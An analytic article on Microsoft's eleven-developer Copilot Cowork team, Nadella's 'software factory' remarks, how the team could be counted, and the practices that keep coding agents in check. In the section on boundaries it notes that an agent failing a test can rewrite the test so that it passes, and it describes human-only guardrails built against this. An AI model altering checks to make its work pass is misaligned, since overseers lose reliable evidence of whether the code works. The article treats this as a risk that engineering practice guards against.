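# Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team as a model for its workforce

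## What Nadella said about the Cowork team

Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's AI agent for carrying out office tasks that take many steps. It is available to users of Microsoft 365, the company's subscription bundle of office programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the small group of developers behind Cowork as an example of how AI is changing the way teams work, and said the same change would reach every kind of job. About three weeks earlier, Microsoft had offered severance packages to more than a quarter of its staff. *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026), published in the business magazine Fortune on 2 December, discussed the team and the severance offer together, and its headline contrasted the eleven developers with a workforce of 223,000. The team is only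 about one in 20,000 of that workforce, so much depends on how well its example applies to the rest of the company.

### Microsoft, codebases and agents

Microsoft makes the Windows operating system, rents out computing power through its Azure cloud, and owns the Xbox games business, the professional network LinkedIn and GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $90.0 billion and net income of $35.8 billion for the three months to 30 June 2026. It had 223,000 employees at the end of that quarter, 5,000 fewer than a year before, according to annual report figures cited in the trade publication CRN (Millward, 2026). Nadella joined the company in 1992, became chief executive in February 2014 and has also chaired the board since June 2021, according to its annual report. He therefore has the power to make Microsoft's teams work the way he says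 they should.

Software starts as instructions written in a programming language, often spread over thousands of files. A product's codebase is all of those files, together with the tests that check them and the scripts that turn them into a running program. Developers on a team seldom edit the shared copy directly. A developer changes a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. Colleagues can see which lines the change adds and removes, automated tests run on it, and a reviewer merges it, asks for corrections or rejects it. It is called a pull request because it asks the codebase's maintainers to "pull" the change in.

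An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model receives a goal, such as fixing a bug in a calendar feature, and chooses a first action, perhaps searching for the file that contains the bug. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. It might edit the file, run the tests, read the error message and edit the file again. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. A coding agent can then open a pull request, as a developer would. Cowork is itself an agent for office work, and its developers use other agents to build it.

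### From the exit offer to the Fortune article

On 26 October 2026 Microsoft announced a severance package called the Voluntary Exit Offer. About 60,000 employees in four countries could apply, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026) puts at roughly 27% of the workforce. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's head of human resources, presented the offer as a new choice for employees and a way for teams to adjust their staffing. Millward pointed out that her post announcing it did not mention AI, but Nadella connected the offer to AI when he discussed it publicly.

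He did so first on The Pragmatic Engineer, a podcast for software developers. Its host, Gergely Orosz, a former Microsoft engineer, recorded the hour-long conversation in Redmond on 12 November and released it on 16 November. Orosz asked whether the exit offer was a prelude to layoffs. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*, reported for the technology news site The Next Web that Nadella did not answer the question. Nadella said the offer was mostly about giving staff more agency, and that he could not promise everything would stay the same.

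In the same exchange Nadella conceded that he could not claim every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" that AI calls for a different way of working. Arshad took this as a possible explanation of the exits, with employees who do not want to change taking the package and going. Another reading fits Nadella's next words at least as well. He described someone who feels "stuck professionally" in a team and can leave, or "vote with your feet", which sounds more like an employee whose team is too slow than one who resists the change. Huxiu's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation of the conversation, makes this clearer. In it Nadella says that, as a former engineer, he would not want to waste his own career in a stagnant team, and that he would rather people in that position stayed, since Microsoft has many other places for them. On either reading, he was admitting that parts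 of the company do not yet work as he wants, so the Cowork team is an example of how he would like Microsoft to work but weak evidence of how it works now.

Nadella also spoke to Orosz about "the 200,000 people at Microsoft", a round figure for the whole workforce. He said he wanted all of them to flourish and was open to their number growing, but they "will have to be configured in different ways". The context suggests he meant arranged differently, much as an engineer arranges the parts of a system. In the Huxiu version, he attributes the exit offer to a change in the make-up of development teams. He points to pay inside Microsoft, where salaries are rising fast for systems and infrastructure engineers and for researchers who train models. The remark is therefore about which skills Microsoft needs and how it groups the people who have them. Nadella did not forecast that the company will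 need fewer people, but when asked directly about layoffs, he declined to give an assurance that it won't.

Two days after the podcast came out, on Wednesday 18 November, Nadella spoke with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference in New York. Much of the conversation was about subjects other than team size. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella at DealBook*, reported his apology for an outage that had taken down Outlook the week before, his warning that AI now finds software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, and his call for a ban on models whose reasoning people cannot read. Sorkin also asked why Microsoft had made the exit offer. Nadella again spoke of agency, this time of making sure employees felt they had some say in their choices.

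Discussing agents and jobs, Nadella described the developers of Cowork. "They build a software factory that builds the product," he said. "They don't build the product." A software factory here is a system of agents, written specifications and checks that produces software. The engineers build and direct the system, and the agents write most of the code. Arshad also quotes at length Nadella's short history of opinion about AI and programming. Nadella said people first refused to believe that AI could ever write software, then decided that it could write all of it and asked why anyone needed software engineers. Now, he said, they are rediscovering that software engineering is alive and is going to thrive, although the team and the engineer's daily work look different. In his account, the Cowork developers are still software engineers.

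Fortune's article appeared on 2 December, two weeks after the summit and slightly longer after the podcast. Fortune uses the word "template" in the headline and a subheading, but Nadella doesn't use it in any of the quotations. In the body of the article, Arshad is more measured, describing the team as a model of what a reimagined team could look like and a future that Nadella sees for much of the company. The difference affects what should be tested. A template is meant to be copied, headcount included, and readers who see 11 paired with 223,000 may imagine a Microsoft made up of very small teams. But the team could instead be an example of a single feature. The one Nadella picked out was the move from building a product to building the system that builds it, and a team of 11 or 60 could make that move.

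### The remark and the recording

The line about eleven developers had spread widely before Fortune used it. Posts on LinkedIn and X said Nadella had described "just 11 developers" who had mastered AI and now built a factory instead of a product. Christian Buckley, who blogs about Microsoft's office software, wanted to use the quotation and first checked it against the official video. He published his findings on 25 November in buckleyPLANET's *Satya's Software Factory Still Needs a Check* (2026).

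The posts quoted Nadella's words about the factory accurately. They come just before the 28-minute mark, and he had used the same term earlier in the interview, when he explained that a developer can now give a factory a goal and leave it to work through sub-agents that each take on part of the job. The number was less exact than the posts suggested. In Buckley's paraphrase, Nadella said that in the last year a team like the one that builds Cowork "is like 11 developers". Buckley took this as a comparison of team sizes and found no evidence in the clip that the Cowork team had shrunk to eleven or had replaced anyone.

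That missing comparison limits what anyone can infer from the number. Supporting a claim that AI lets eleven people do the work of fifty or a hundred requires the size of an earlier team on the same product, or of a team elsewhere that built something of similar scope without agents. Nadella gave neither on the DealBook stage. He also gave the figure of eleven as approximate, and the count depends on whom one includes. His statement that a small team builds a significant product is interesting, but it doesn't measure productivity.

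Buckley thought the most important line was one that the posts had mostly passed over. After saying that the factory builds the product, Nadella added that this "level of indirection" is "going to happen in all jobs". Indirection is a programmer's term for reaching something through an intermediary. In the Huxiu version of the podcast, Nadella offers a comparison from the history of computing. Programmers once wrote the processor's instructions by hand, in assembly language. Later they wrote in more readable languages, and a program called a compiler translated their code into those instructions. Programming survived, but at a higher level. In an accounts department, the same change would mean that accountants design and supervise a system that prepares the monthly accounts, instead of preparing them themselves as they do today.

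Buckley's comparison with the video therefore undercuts the story that AI cut the team down to eleven, but it also shows that Nadella himself, not the press, applied the remark widely. buckleyPLANET adds that the subject of jobs came up only because of the exit offer, and that knowing this changes how the line about "all jobs" reads, since Nadella was explaining how he expects a company of Microsoft's size to organise its work. Buckley took no position on the offer itself, but thought some of the coverage that treated the Cowork team as the justification for it was rather breathless.

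### The argument in steps

The argument below is a reconstruction from Nadella's remarks on the two occasions, which he did not present as a formal argument. It adds steps that he did not state but that the conclusion needs.

1. About eleven developers build Copilot Cowork.
2. So few people can do it because they build and direct a software factory, while agents write the product.
3. What the factory produces is good enough, in quality and in cost, to justify working this way.
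4. Other software teams can work in the same way.
5. So can people in other jobs.

Therefore Microsoft must arrange its workforce differently.

The size of the team, the factory and the extension to all jobs come from the DealBook interview. The conclusion comes from the podcast, which Orosz had recorded six days earlier, where it was part of an answer about the exit offer. Nadella never explicitly connected them. Listeners still had good reason to hear the example as a justification for what Microsoft was doing, because he used it when the subject was jobs, a few weeks after the company had invited 60,000 people to consider leaving, and immediately generalised from it. A defender could fairly object that an illustration given on a conference stage shouldn't be held to the standard of a proof, but it is still worth examining how well the example supports Microsoft's actions.

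The argument depends heavily on the word "because" in the second premise. A team can be small for reasons that have little to do with its tools. Cowork is a new product, so its developers did not inherit decades of old code, and a team inside Microsoft can build on services that other Microsoft teams run. The software factory may still have had a large effect, but if these circumstances account for most of the result, a team that copied the factory without them would not get the same benefit.

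Nadella's remarks about the team give the least support to the premise about quality and cost. A small team is not a good model if its software fails often or if running the agents costs more than the salaries saved, and he gave Sorkin no figures on either. The two generalisations also need their own evidence. Success at Cowork would not show that the Windows developers could work in the same way. Even if the method worked for all of Microsoft's software, it might still not suit a lawyer or a sales manager, whose work automated tests cannot assess.

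The conclusion is more modest than it may sound, and it could hold even if one premise were false. If software factories suited only software teams, Microsoft would still have reason to rearrange those teams, which are a large part of the company. Even together, the five premises would not establish that Microsoft needs fewer people. Developers who can build a product with a team of eleven might build more products, and a company that sells software may well prefer that to a smaller payroll. Nadella's reference to 200,000 people "and growing" is consistent with this.

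## Who counts as the Cowork team

Microsoft has not said exactly who is on the Cowork team, so outsiders cannot directly check Nadella's figure of eleven developers. The company has described what the product does, how it came about and what it runs on, and one of its engineers has given a second figure, nine. Those details are enough to work out roughly what eleven people could have built and what they must have taken from others.

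### What Cowork does

Copilot is Microsoft's brand name for its AI assistants. The simplest, Copilot Chat, answers questions. With Cowork, a user describes a result and the agent carries out the steps to produce it, according to *Copilot Cowork*, which Berry (2026) wrote for customers of the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft.

Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork*, the March 2026 post announcing the product, gave preparing for a customer meeting as an example. Suppose an account manager asks Cowork to get everything ready. Cowork turns the request into a plan and starts on it in the background. It searches the manager's emails, past meetings and files for material on the customer, and proposes time in the calendar for preparation. It then writes a briefing document, a supporting analysis and a set of slides, and drafts an email that updates the customer on key decisions, with the latest files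 attached. If the request is unclear, Cowork stops and prompts the manager for clarification. The manager can also pause the work or change the plan, and approves changes, such as the new calendar entry, before Cowork makes them. The finished files are stored in Microsoft 365, where colleagues can edit them.

Customers need a Copilot licence to use Cowork and pay separately for each task. The price of a task depends on the model used, how much material Cowork retrieves, how many tools it uses and how long it runs.

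### From an empty repository to the Fortune 500

Bas Brekelmans, an engineer on the team, described the development of Copilot Cowork in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026), which Microsoft published on its engineering site on 2 November. A handful of engineers started the codebase from scratch in January 2026. The same month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, unveiled an agent for office work called Claude Cowork, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork tool is coming to Microsoft Copilot*.

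Microsoft announced its own version, Copilot Cowork, in March and tried it with a small group of customers. It opened the product to members of Frontier, its early-access programme, on 30 March and released it worldwide on 16 June. Microsoft says going from an empty repository to worldwide release took about four and a half months, which would place the first commit near the end of January. The team later rewrote the runtime, the software that executes users' tasks, in a different programming language while customers were using it.

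By the June release, more than half of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). Five months later, Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) put the share at nearly 80%, or almost 400 companies, and described engagement with Cowork as approaching that of Outlook and of Teams.

Those figures show how many large companies have allowed Cowork, but they are weak evidence of how much employees use it. A company with ten users counts as much as one with ten thousand, and Microsoft gave neither a number of users nor a definition of engagement. The pool of possible users was also small in the summer. Constantin (2026) reported in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* that only 4.5% of Microsoft 365 users were paying for Copilot in June, and Cowork requires a Copilot licence. But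 Cowork is off by default, so an administrator at each of those companies had to decide to turn it on. Hundreds of large companies have let it work on their email and files, a far more demanding test than a demonstration or an internal tool would face, so if eleven people did build it, how they did so is worth explaining.

### Nine engineers and eleven developers

The number nine comes from a single day. Brekelmans wrote in Jaloza that nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the main branch of Cowork's backend on Wednesday 21 October. The backend is the part of the product that runs on Microsoft's servers, not the interface that users see. The count therefore leaves out anyone who worked only on the interface, and any backend engineer who was on holiday or doing other work that day.

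Nadella's figure of about eleven, which Arshad gives as "just 11 developers", covers developers of any kind. The two numbers are easy to reconcile, since a team of eleven could well have had two members who merged nothing into the backend on 21 October. But they would also fit a group of eleven backend engineers, with other people building the interface. Users open Cowork with a switch in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, which also contains Copilot Chat, and Microsoft hasn't said whether the Cowork developers or a separate team build Cowork's part of that app.

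Neither number describes the group that produced the June release. The nine merged their changes four months after it, and Nadella was speaking in November. The best evidence for the earlier period is Brekelmans's description of a "handful" of engineers in January and a "small team" after that. It suggests that the team started small and stayed small, rather than shrinking because of AI.

### What the team took from others

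Most of what happens when the account manager asks for a meeting packet depends on things that the Cowork developers did not build.

Language models read the emails and write the briefing. At the June release these were Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and customers in Frontier could also choose OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That option was easy to miss, and Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* came with a note that its interviewer could find no documentation for using Cowork with non-Anthropic models. By mid-November Microsoft had added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 within a week. Microsoft also has its own models for Cowork, including one that sets how much reasoning each step gets. Training models is a specialised job, and nothing in Nadella's description of the team suggests that the eleven do it.

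It is harder to say how much of the agent itself came from Anthropic. In the March announcement, Microsoft wrote that it had worked closely with Anthropic and had "integrated the technology behind Claude Cowork" into Copilot. That technology could be just Anthropic's models and the means of calling them, or it could also include code for the loop in which the agent plans, acts and checks the result. VentureBeat described the two products as having the "same DNA" but noted a large practical difference. Claude Cowork was a desktop program that worked in folders on the user's own computer, while Copilot Cowork runs in the cloud. Microsoft executive Jared Spataro told Fortune (2026) that not working locally was "a feature, not a bug", because a desktop agent lacked access to company data in the cloud and raised security concerns when many employees used it. So the Microsoft team had to do some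 engineering of its own, however much it took from Anthropic.

It also had an example to follow, although the developers started in January with an empty repository. Spataro credited Anthropic with demonstrating the value of such agents and showing "practically what it could look like", and added that "Microsoft is all about commercialization." Teams building new products often spend months finding out what the product should do and whether anyone wants it. Some of that was already known from Claude Cowork by the time Microsoft announced its version.

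The emails, meetings and files reach the model through Work IQ, a layer of Microsoft 365 that connects an organisation's data so that AI tools can find what is relevant to a task. Work IQ comes with the Copilot licence and also serves other Copilot features. Microsoft 365's existing security rules on identity and permissions apply to Cowork by default, as do each customer's compliance policies, and tasks run in a protected environment in Microsoft's cloud. The briefing and the slides are Word and PowerPoint files, and both programs are decades older than Cowork.

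The remaining part is the layer in the middle, which Microsoft calls an "agentic execution layer". This software has to keep track of the plan, call the right models and tools, wait for the user's approval and keep a long task going without losing its place. That is serious engineering, and customers would quickly notice if it failed, but it is only one part of what they pay for.

Connecting that layer to the rest also took work. Microsoft 365's audit log covered Cowork at the June release, as did eDiscovery, the tool companies use to find documents for lawsuits. Microsoft scheduled retention controls, which set how long customers keep data, for 22 June, and listed Data Loss Prevention, which stops sensitive information from leaving a company, as still to come. The staggered dates suggest that each connection was a separate job. Microsoft has not said whether the Cowork developers, the teams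 that own the security tools, or both did this work.

### Design, sales, support and legal work

A paid product also needs people who don't work on its code. Microsoft has not said who these people are for Cowork, but there is evidence of their work.

Pricing Cowork, at least, involved people other than the 11 developers. Charles Lamanna, whom ITPro identifies as Microsoft's executive vice president for Copilot, Agents, and Platform, wrote in the June release post that customers had been asking for months how to budget for a product with variable prices. To help them, Microsoft sorted tasks into light, medium and heavy, described four types of user and published a spreadsheet for estimating the bill. It also compared Cowork's running costs with those of Claude Cowork in 125 test runs, and credited that analysis in a footnote to "internal Microsoft teams".

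Cowork also needed legal work. When it reached Frontier, customers had to have Anthropic enabled as a subprocessor, an outside company that handles their data on Microsoft's behalf. Organisations in the European Union had to switch Cowork on explicitly because of rules about where their data may go, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026). Lawyers and privacy specialists have to handle the contracts and compliance reviews for such arrangements. Sales and support probably fall to the people who already sell and support Microsoft 365, since Cowork is an addition to a Copilot licence.

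Design and product management are the least clear. A product manager usually decides what a product should do and in what order to build it. Brekelmans wrote in Jaloza that the engineers wrote specifications and set the architecture and security boundaries, so they may do some product management themselves. Whether Cowork also has its own product managers and designers matters a good deal to anyone who wants to copy the team. The team would be remarkable if its eleven developers chose the features and designed the screens as well as directing the agents, but fairly ordinary, apart from its tools, if they had a dozen colleagues in other roles.

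### Three ways to count

The size of the team depends on which of these people belong to it, and there are at least three reasonable rules.

Counting the people who change Cowork's code comes closest to what Nadella said. That gives about nine to eleven people, plus any interface developers missing from those numbers. It is less clear whether to include the people who write Cowork's plugins, which are add-ons that connect it to other programs. In November Microsoft listed its own plugins for Planner and Viva Engage, two other Microsoft 365 products, and a sales plugin with 19 skills. If the teams behind those products wrote the plugins, and if the plugins are part of Cowork, then more than eleven people write its code. The more natural reading covers only the core service, and on that reading the first premise of Nadella's argument is probably about right.

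Counting everyone who works on Cowork full time would add designers, product managers, testers and support staff. It might also exclude a developer or two who split their time between products. Microsoft has not published this count. If there were three of these other staff for every developer, which is a generous assumption, the team would have 44 members. That is still small for a product used at almost 400 of the largest American companies. Nadella's general point about small teams would still hold, but a manager who took 11 as the number of people to assign would be 33 short.

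The broadest rule counts everyone without whom Cowork could not run, including the people who train the models at Anthropic and OpenAI, the teams behind Work IQ and Microsoft 365 security, and data centre staff. The total is certainly in the thousands and has no natural limit, since Cowork also depends on chip factories and power stations. No software company has ever had a small team by this rule, so it can't be used to criticise Cowork in particular. It does show that the claim that eleven people build Cowork, which has some support, is very different from the claim that eleven people are enough to provide it, which has none.

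Constantin reported in June that Jacob Andreou, whom Nadella had put in charge of Copilot in March, oversaw more than 11,000 people, about a thousand for each of Nadella's 11 developers. That figure does not measure the size of the Cowork team. Andreou's organisation combines the consumer and business versions of Copilot, and was building an app to bring together chat, coding and other agent features, so many of those people had little to do with Cowork. The figure also excludes Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees. The Cowork developers may not even be among the 11,000, because Lamanna, another executive vice president with Copilot in his title, announced the product's release. Microsoft has not made clear which of the two executives they work for.

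A fairer way to count shared work is by the time it takes. If people in an organisation of 11,000 spent an average of 1% of their time on things Cowork needed, their contribution would equal 110 full-time jobs, ten times the size of Nadella's team. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true share could be much lower or higher. But small contributions across a very large organisation can add up to more work than a small team does, and a count of developers leaves them out.

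### Small teams on shared platforms

Nadella could reply that small teams have always built on platforms that other people made, and that nobody includes those people in the headcount. Someone who writes a phone app alone is a one-person team, even though the app depends on an operating system that took thousands of engineers to build. Instagram, which ran on servers rented from Amazon, had 13 employees and about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012.

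The figure of 11 developers is defensible. By the usual convention, the Cowork team is the group that builds and runs Cowork, and the people behind Work IQ or Claude belong to other teams. It would be unreasonable to hold Nadella to a stricter standard than start-up founders who boast about a small staff.

However, the reply weakens the case for the software factory. Instagram's 13 employees had no coding agents. If good platforms were enough to let them serve tens of millions of people in 2012, the small size of the Cowork team in 2026 is not by itself evidence that AI made the difference. The missing comparison with a team that worked without agents would separate the effect of agents from that of platforms only if that team had built on the same Microsoft platforms.

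Instagram could ignore how many engineers Amazon had because Amazon paid them. Microsoft, however, pays both the Cowork developers and the people who build Work IQ, secure Microsoft 365 and run the cloud, and all of them are among its 223,000 employees. To use Cowork as a model for its whole workforce, Microsoft would also have to work out how many people the platforms need, which it can't do by counting the developers who build on them.

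## What a software factory is

Nadella says the Cowork team is small because its developers build a software factory, and the factory builds the product. How well this explains the team's size depends on what the factory does and how much work it leaves for the developers. The best evidence is Bas Brekelmans's account of the team's methods. He told the podcast Microsoft Teams Insider that he "basically started the project". Before that, he worked on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. He knows how the team works, but he is describing his own success on a website that his employer runs.

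### A definition

As Nadella applies the term to Cowork, a software factory is a system that turns written specifications into working software. Agents write the code, and checks accept or reject each change before it reaches customers. The engineers write the specifications, design the checks and decide what the agents may touch.

Engineers who run a factory also respond to mistakes differently, by improving the factory itself. Suppose an agent writes a feature that shows meetings in the wrong time zone. Correcting the feature would improve the product once. An engineer can also improve every later feature that handles time by adding a rule about time zones to the agents' instructions and a test that catches violations.

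Others use the term somewhat differently. Software Engineering Daily's *Steve Yegge on Building Software Factories* (2026) applies it to teams of named, persistent agents that hold roles, communicate with each other and produce code around the clock. The US Air Force has used it since the late 2010s for its in-house development units. Jay Parikh, who leads the Microsoft group responsible for GitHub and much of the company's AI infrastructure, talks of an "Agent Factory" in *Microsoft’s Agent Factory*, a podcast from the investment firm Madrona.

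Nadella has used the phrase in at least three ways. In a July 2025 memo to staff, he wrote that Bill Gates had imagined Microsoft as a software factory, meaning a company not tied to any one product, and that this idea was no longer enough. *Satya Nadella wants your PC to become 'an infinite software factory'* (Amir, 2026), published by TechRadar, reports that he has more recently applied the phrase to the personal computer, with the idea that every employee should build apps with Copilot. Someone who asks Copilot for an app to track holiday requests may write no specification and run no tests, which is very different from how the Cowork team works.

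### Other ways of programming with AI

Code completion is the oldest common use of AI in programming. A developer types the start of a function, and the model suggests the rest for the developer to accept or reject. Nadella told Orosz that GitHub Copilot began this way. A rival editor called Cursor then built a strong agent mode, which Microsoft matched, and in 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code moved much of the work to the command line, where developers give instructions as text. Within about six months the traditional programming editor "kind of faded away", in the words Constantin quotes. With completion, a person sees every suggestion as it arrives, so a team can't produce code much faster than its members can read it.

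One developer directing one agent can work much faster. Doubrovkine (2026), a manager who codes alongside a full-time job, described his routine on his blog. He thought of a change and told Copilot to make it. Copilot wrote the code, opened a pull request, got a review from another AI, responded to the comments and kept going until the tests passed. Only then did he read the change himself and mark it as ready for another engineer. He was limited by his time, his memory and the number of changes he could keep in his head at once. He reasoned that if a manager could open more than 20 pull requests a week this way, five full-time engineers with agents would open hundreds, and that human attention had already become the bottleneck.

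His routine had several parts of a factory, including an AI reviewer. But much of what made it work was knowledge in his head, such as which changes were worth making and what a good one looked like. A factory has to put that knowledge into specifications, instructions and checks, so that agents can use it when nobody is thinking about their task.

A single agent can already do much of its work without help, so how long it works alone is a poor way to tell it from a software factory. Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 pull requests written by Copilot and found no human intervention in 58% of them. Where developers did step in, the median was two rounds of exchange, often over small, focused requests, and the agent had already done most of its work in the first run. These figures are weak evidence of quality, since the sample includes pull requests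 that nobody merged. Nadi also found that some developers had to repeat guidance or guide Copilot through several versions of the same pull request. A factory should save them much of that repetition, because engineers can record the guidance once for all the agents.

"Vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, is at the casual end of programming with AI. The user describes a program, runs whatever the model produces without reading the code, and asks for changes if something looks wrong. This is fine for a weekend project, but if a product that can read a company's email were built this way, nobody could say whether its code was safe.

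Software companies also had plenty of automation before software factories. When a developer proposes a change, a build system typically turns the code into a program and tests it, and a release system later installs the new version on the company's servers. Programmers call this continuous integration and deployment. A software factory normally includes these systems and adds agents that write the code and agents that review it.

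### The term before AI agents

The term "software factory" is almost as old as the software industry. In 1968 Robert Bemer of General Electric proposed a software factory in which programmers would do all their work inside one computer-controlled environment, with standard tools and records of past projects. The same year Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs told a NATO conference that programmers should be able to pick ready-made components from a catalogue, as other engineers did. Software at the time often arrived late and cost more than buyers expected, and both men hoped manufacturing methods would help.

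Japanese companies took the name more literally. Hitachi opened its Software Works in 1969, and NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu organised factories in the following decade. Michael Cusumano, a management scholar at MIT, studied them in *Japan's Software Factories* (1991). The factories employed thousands of people and relied on standard procedures, shared tools, training and the reuse of earlier code. For example, Toshiba's factory at Fuchu wrote control software for power stations and other industrial plants, and could reuse much of one system in the next.

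Microsoft's own programme began in 2004 with *Software Factories*, a book by Jack Greenfield, Keith Short and two colleagues. A factory in their sense served one family of similar products, such as web services. Experts first worked out what the products had in common and how they could differ. They created a small specialised language for describing the differences, and a generator that turned each description into code. Developers wrote the rest by hand. Microsoft released several such factories as additions to Visual Studio, its programming tool.

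An agent can attempt an unexpected change described in ordinary English, while a generator could handle only the variations its designers had foreseen. The generators had one advantage, in that they always produced the same code from the same description. An agent may answer the same request in two different ways, and both may be wrong, so a modern factory needs far more checking than Greenfield and Short's did. The factory's purpose has also changed. Hitachi wanted to coordinate a very large number of programmers, while Nadella presents the factory as the reason a team can have only eleven developers.

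### The features Nadella listed

On The Pragmatic Engineer, Orosz asked Nadella what makes up a modern software factory. In the version Huxiu published, Nadella said he was still working out the pattern by watching Microsoft's own teams, then gave four features he considered fairly settled. The list is a chief executive's summary of what he has seen across the company, so Cowork may not have all four features.

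Nadella started with code, which he said has changed from an input into an output. Engineers used to type code themselves, but now they supply requirements, specifications and documents that describe the main parts of a system and how they fit together. Because models can produce code so cheaply, Nadella no longer regards it as the core asset. In principle, a company that lost its code but kept a complete specification and a full set of tests could have agents write it again. Few companies have specifications that complete, however, because a mature product contains thousands of small decisions that engineers made while coding and recorded only in the code.

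As writing code takes less work, Nadella continued, verifying it becomes the part that takes the most. A company whose agents produce ten times as many changes has ten times as many to check, and a fault that reaches customers does as much damage as before. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reported merging 30 to 70 pull requests a day after its founders asked all staff in August 2025 to aim to double their productivity within a year. Much of its account describes how it kept its systems from failing at that pace.

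Nadella also wants models from different families to review one another's work, and compared letting a family review its own work to letting an athlete referee the match. Models from the same developer tend to share training data and methods, so they may miss the same mistakes. He said a company that relies on one family also takes on that family's alignment problem, meaning any mismatch between how its models behave and what people want from them. Brekelmans mentions agent reviewers that sometimes disagree, which would fit Nadella's description, although two reviewers built on the same model can also disagree.

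The last feature is repair after release. A running program keeps logs, which are records of what it did and where it failed. A factory feeds these logs to its agents, which use them to repair faults and confirm that the repairs work. The factory then deploys each repair that passes the tests. Nadella said the Windows team was building a process like this, from crash records to security patches.

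Nadella's comparison with the arrival of compilers is weak on trust. Programmers seldom read the instructions a compiler produces, because the compiler follows fixed rules and almost always translates correctly. A specification in English has gaps, and an agent fills them with guesses. Nadella seems well aware of the problem. In the same interview he warned that agents were becoming more capable but less reliable, and said that systems should separate intelligence from the permission to act.

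### One change, from specification to release

The Cowork team separates the two much as Nadella recommends. Brekelmans wrote in Jaloza that agents could propose changes but "could not decide what was allowed to happen". Suppose, for example, that customers complain that Cowork keeps proposing time to prepare for meetings during their lunch break.

An engineer decides the problem is worth fixing and writes a specification. The specification might require Cowork to propose only times within the user's working hours, to treat lunch as busy, and never to open colleagues' calendars while looking for a free slot. All the later steps depend on the specification, since agents and tests can only work towards the result it describes. Brekelmans says his team wrote clearer specifications as part of its new way of working.

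An agent then writes the code and opens a pull request. It has some freedom over how to solve the problem, within the architecture and security boundaries the engineers have set. For example, if the easiest solution involved reading colleagues' calendars, a boundary on data access should block it, however good the agent's justification.

Automated checks and agent reviewers examine the pull request, as they do every change to Cowork. If they all approve a small calendar fix, an engineer may give it little attention. The engineers concentrate on riskier changes, effects in the live product, and cases where the checks or reviewers disagree. If the calendar fix needed new access to mailboxes, for example, a person should review it carefully.

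Brekelmans credits the merges to the engineers, but nine people who merge more than a thousand changes in a day cannot read most of them closely. They must decide on routine changes largely through rules they set beforehand. Once the fix is live, they are still responsible for judging the result. Customers might keep complaining because they wanted preparation time in the morning and had mentioned lunch only as an example. The code would match its specification, and an engineer would have to notice that the specification was wrong.

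On this evidence, Nadella exaggerated when he said that the developers don't build the product. They decide what Cowork should do, how its parts fit together and whether a result is acceptable, which is a large part of what people usually mean by building software. They have handed over most of the coding ("most" is Brekelmans's word). The factory saves them time on writing code and reading routine changes, but adds work on specifications, boundaries and checks. It explains the small team only if it saves much more time than they spend on that added work.

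### The practices behind the factory

Brekelmans groups the team's methods into six practices: testing the checks themselves, specifying work, keeping agents within boundaries, preserving what the team learns, shaping the codebase for parallel work and limiting automated loops. None of these were in the original plan. Every few weeks, he wrote, the agents got better, part of the team's process stopped working, and the team adapted.

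A similar project at OpenAI helps show why a team would need these practices. In February 2026 Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer there, described how a few engineers had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build an internal product in five months without writing any of its code by hand. He called their work "harness engineering", the harness being the instructions, tools and tests that surround a model.

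Lopopolo's team made slow progress at first, which he attributed to an environment that did not give Codex enough to work with. When a task failed, the engineers usually worked out what the agent was missing, such as a tool or a clear rule, and had Codex add it, rather than just telling it to try again. Specifying work therefore involves more than describing a feature, because even a good description is of limited use to an agent that cannot start the program and check whether the feature works.

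Boundaries are most useful when an agent cannot change them. An agent that fails a test can fix its code, but it can also change the test so that it passes. GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* (2026) describes a separate project in which a researcher wanted a set of tests that Copilot could not change. With Copilot's help, the researcher designed a series of guardrails that only people can update.

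A team has to record what it learns because an agent usually starts a task with only what its model learned in training and the information someone has given it access to. If two engineers agree in a chat that Cowork should always show dates in the user's own format, the next agent won't follow the rule unless one of them records it. OpenAI's engineers kept such knowledge in the codebase. They first tried one large file of instructions, which worked badly, and replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents. An agent regularly looked for outdated documents and proposed corrections.

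If twenty agents edit the same file at once, many of their changes will conflict. Dividing a codebase into separate parts, with fixed rules for how they connect, lets agents work in parallel. At OpenAI, engineers split each area of the product into layers, allowed the layers to depend on one another in only one direction, and used automated checks to reject violations. Lopopolo observed that companies usually put off this sort of strictness until they have hundreds of engineers. GitHub similarly came to the view that improving code readability, tests and documentation, which developers tend to postpone, is now the most important work in a codebase meant for agents.

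Loops need limits because two agents can keep responding to each other for a long time. One agent objects to the code, the other revises it, and the revision prompts new objections. Each round uses tokens, which cost money, and the code may not improve. A cap on rounds, time or spending would stop the exchange and leave the matter to a person. Brekelmans writes that the practices are meant to help a team move fast while watching cost, reliability and security.

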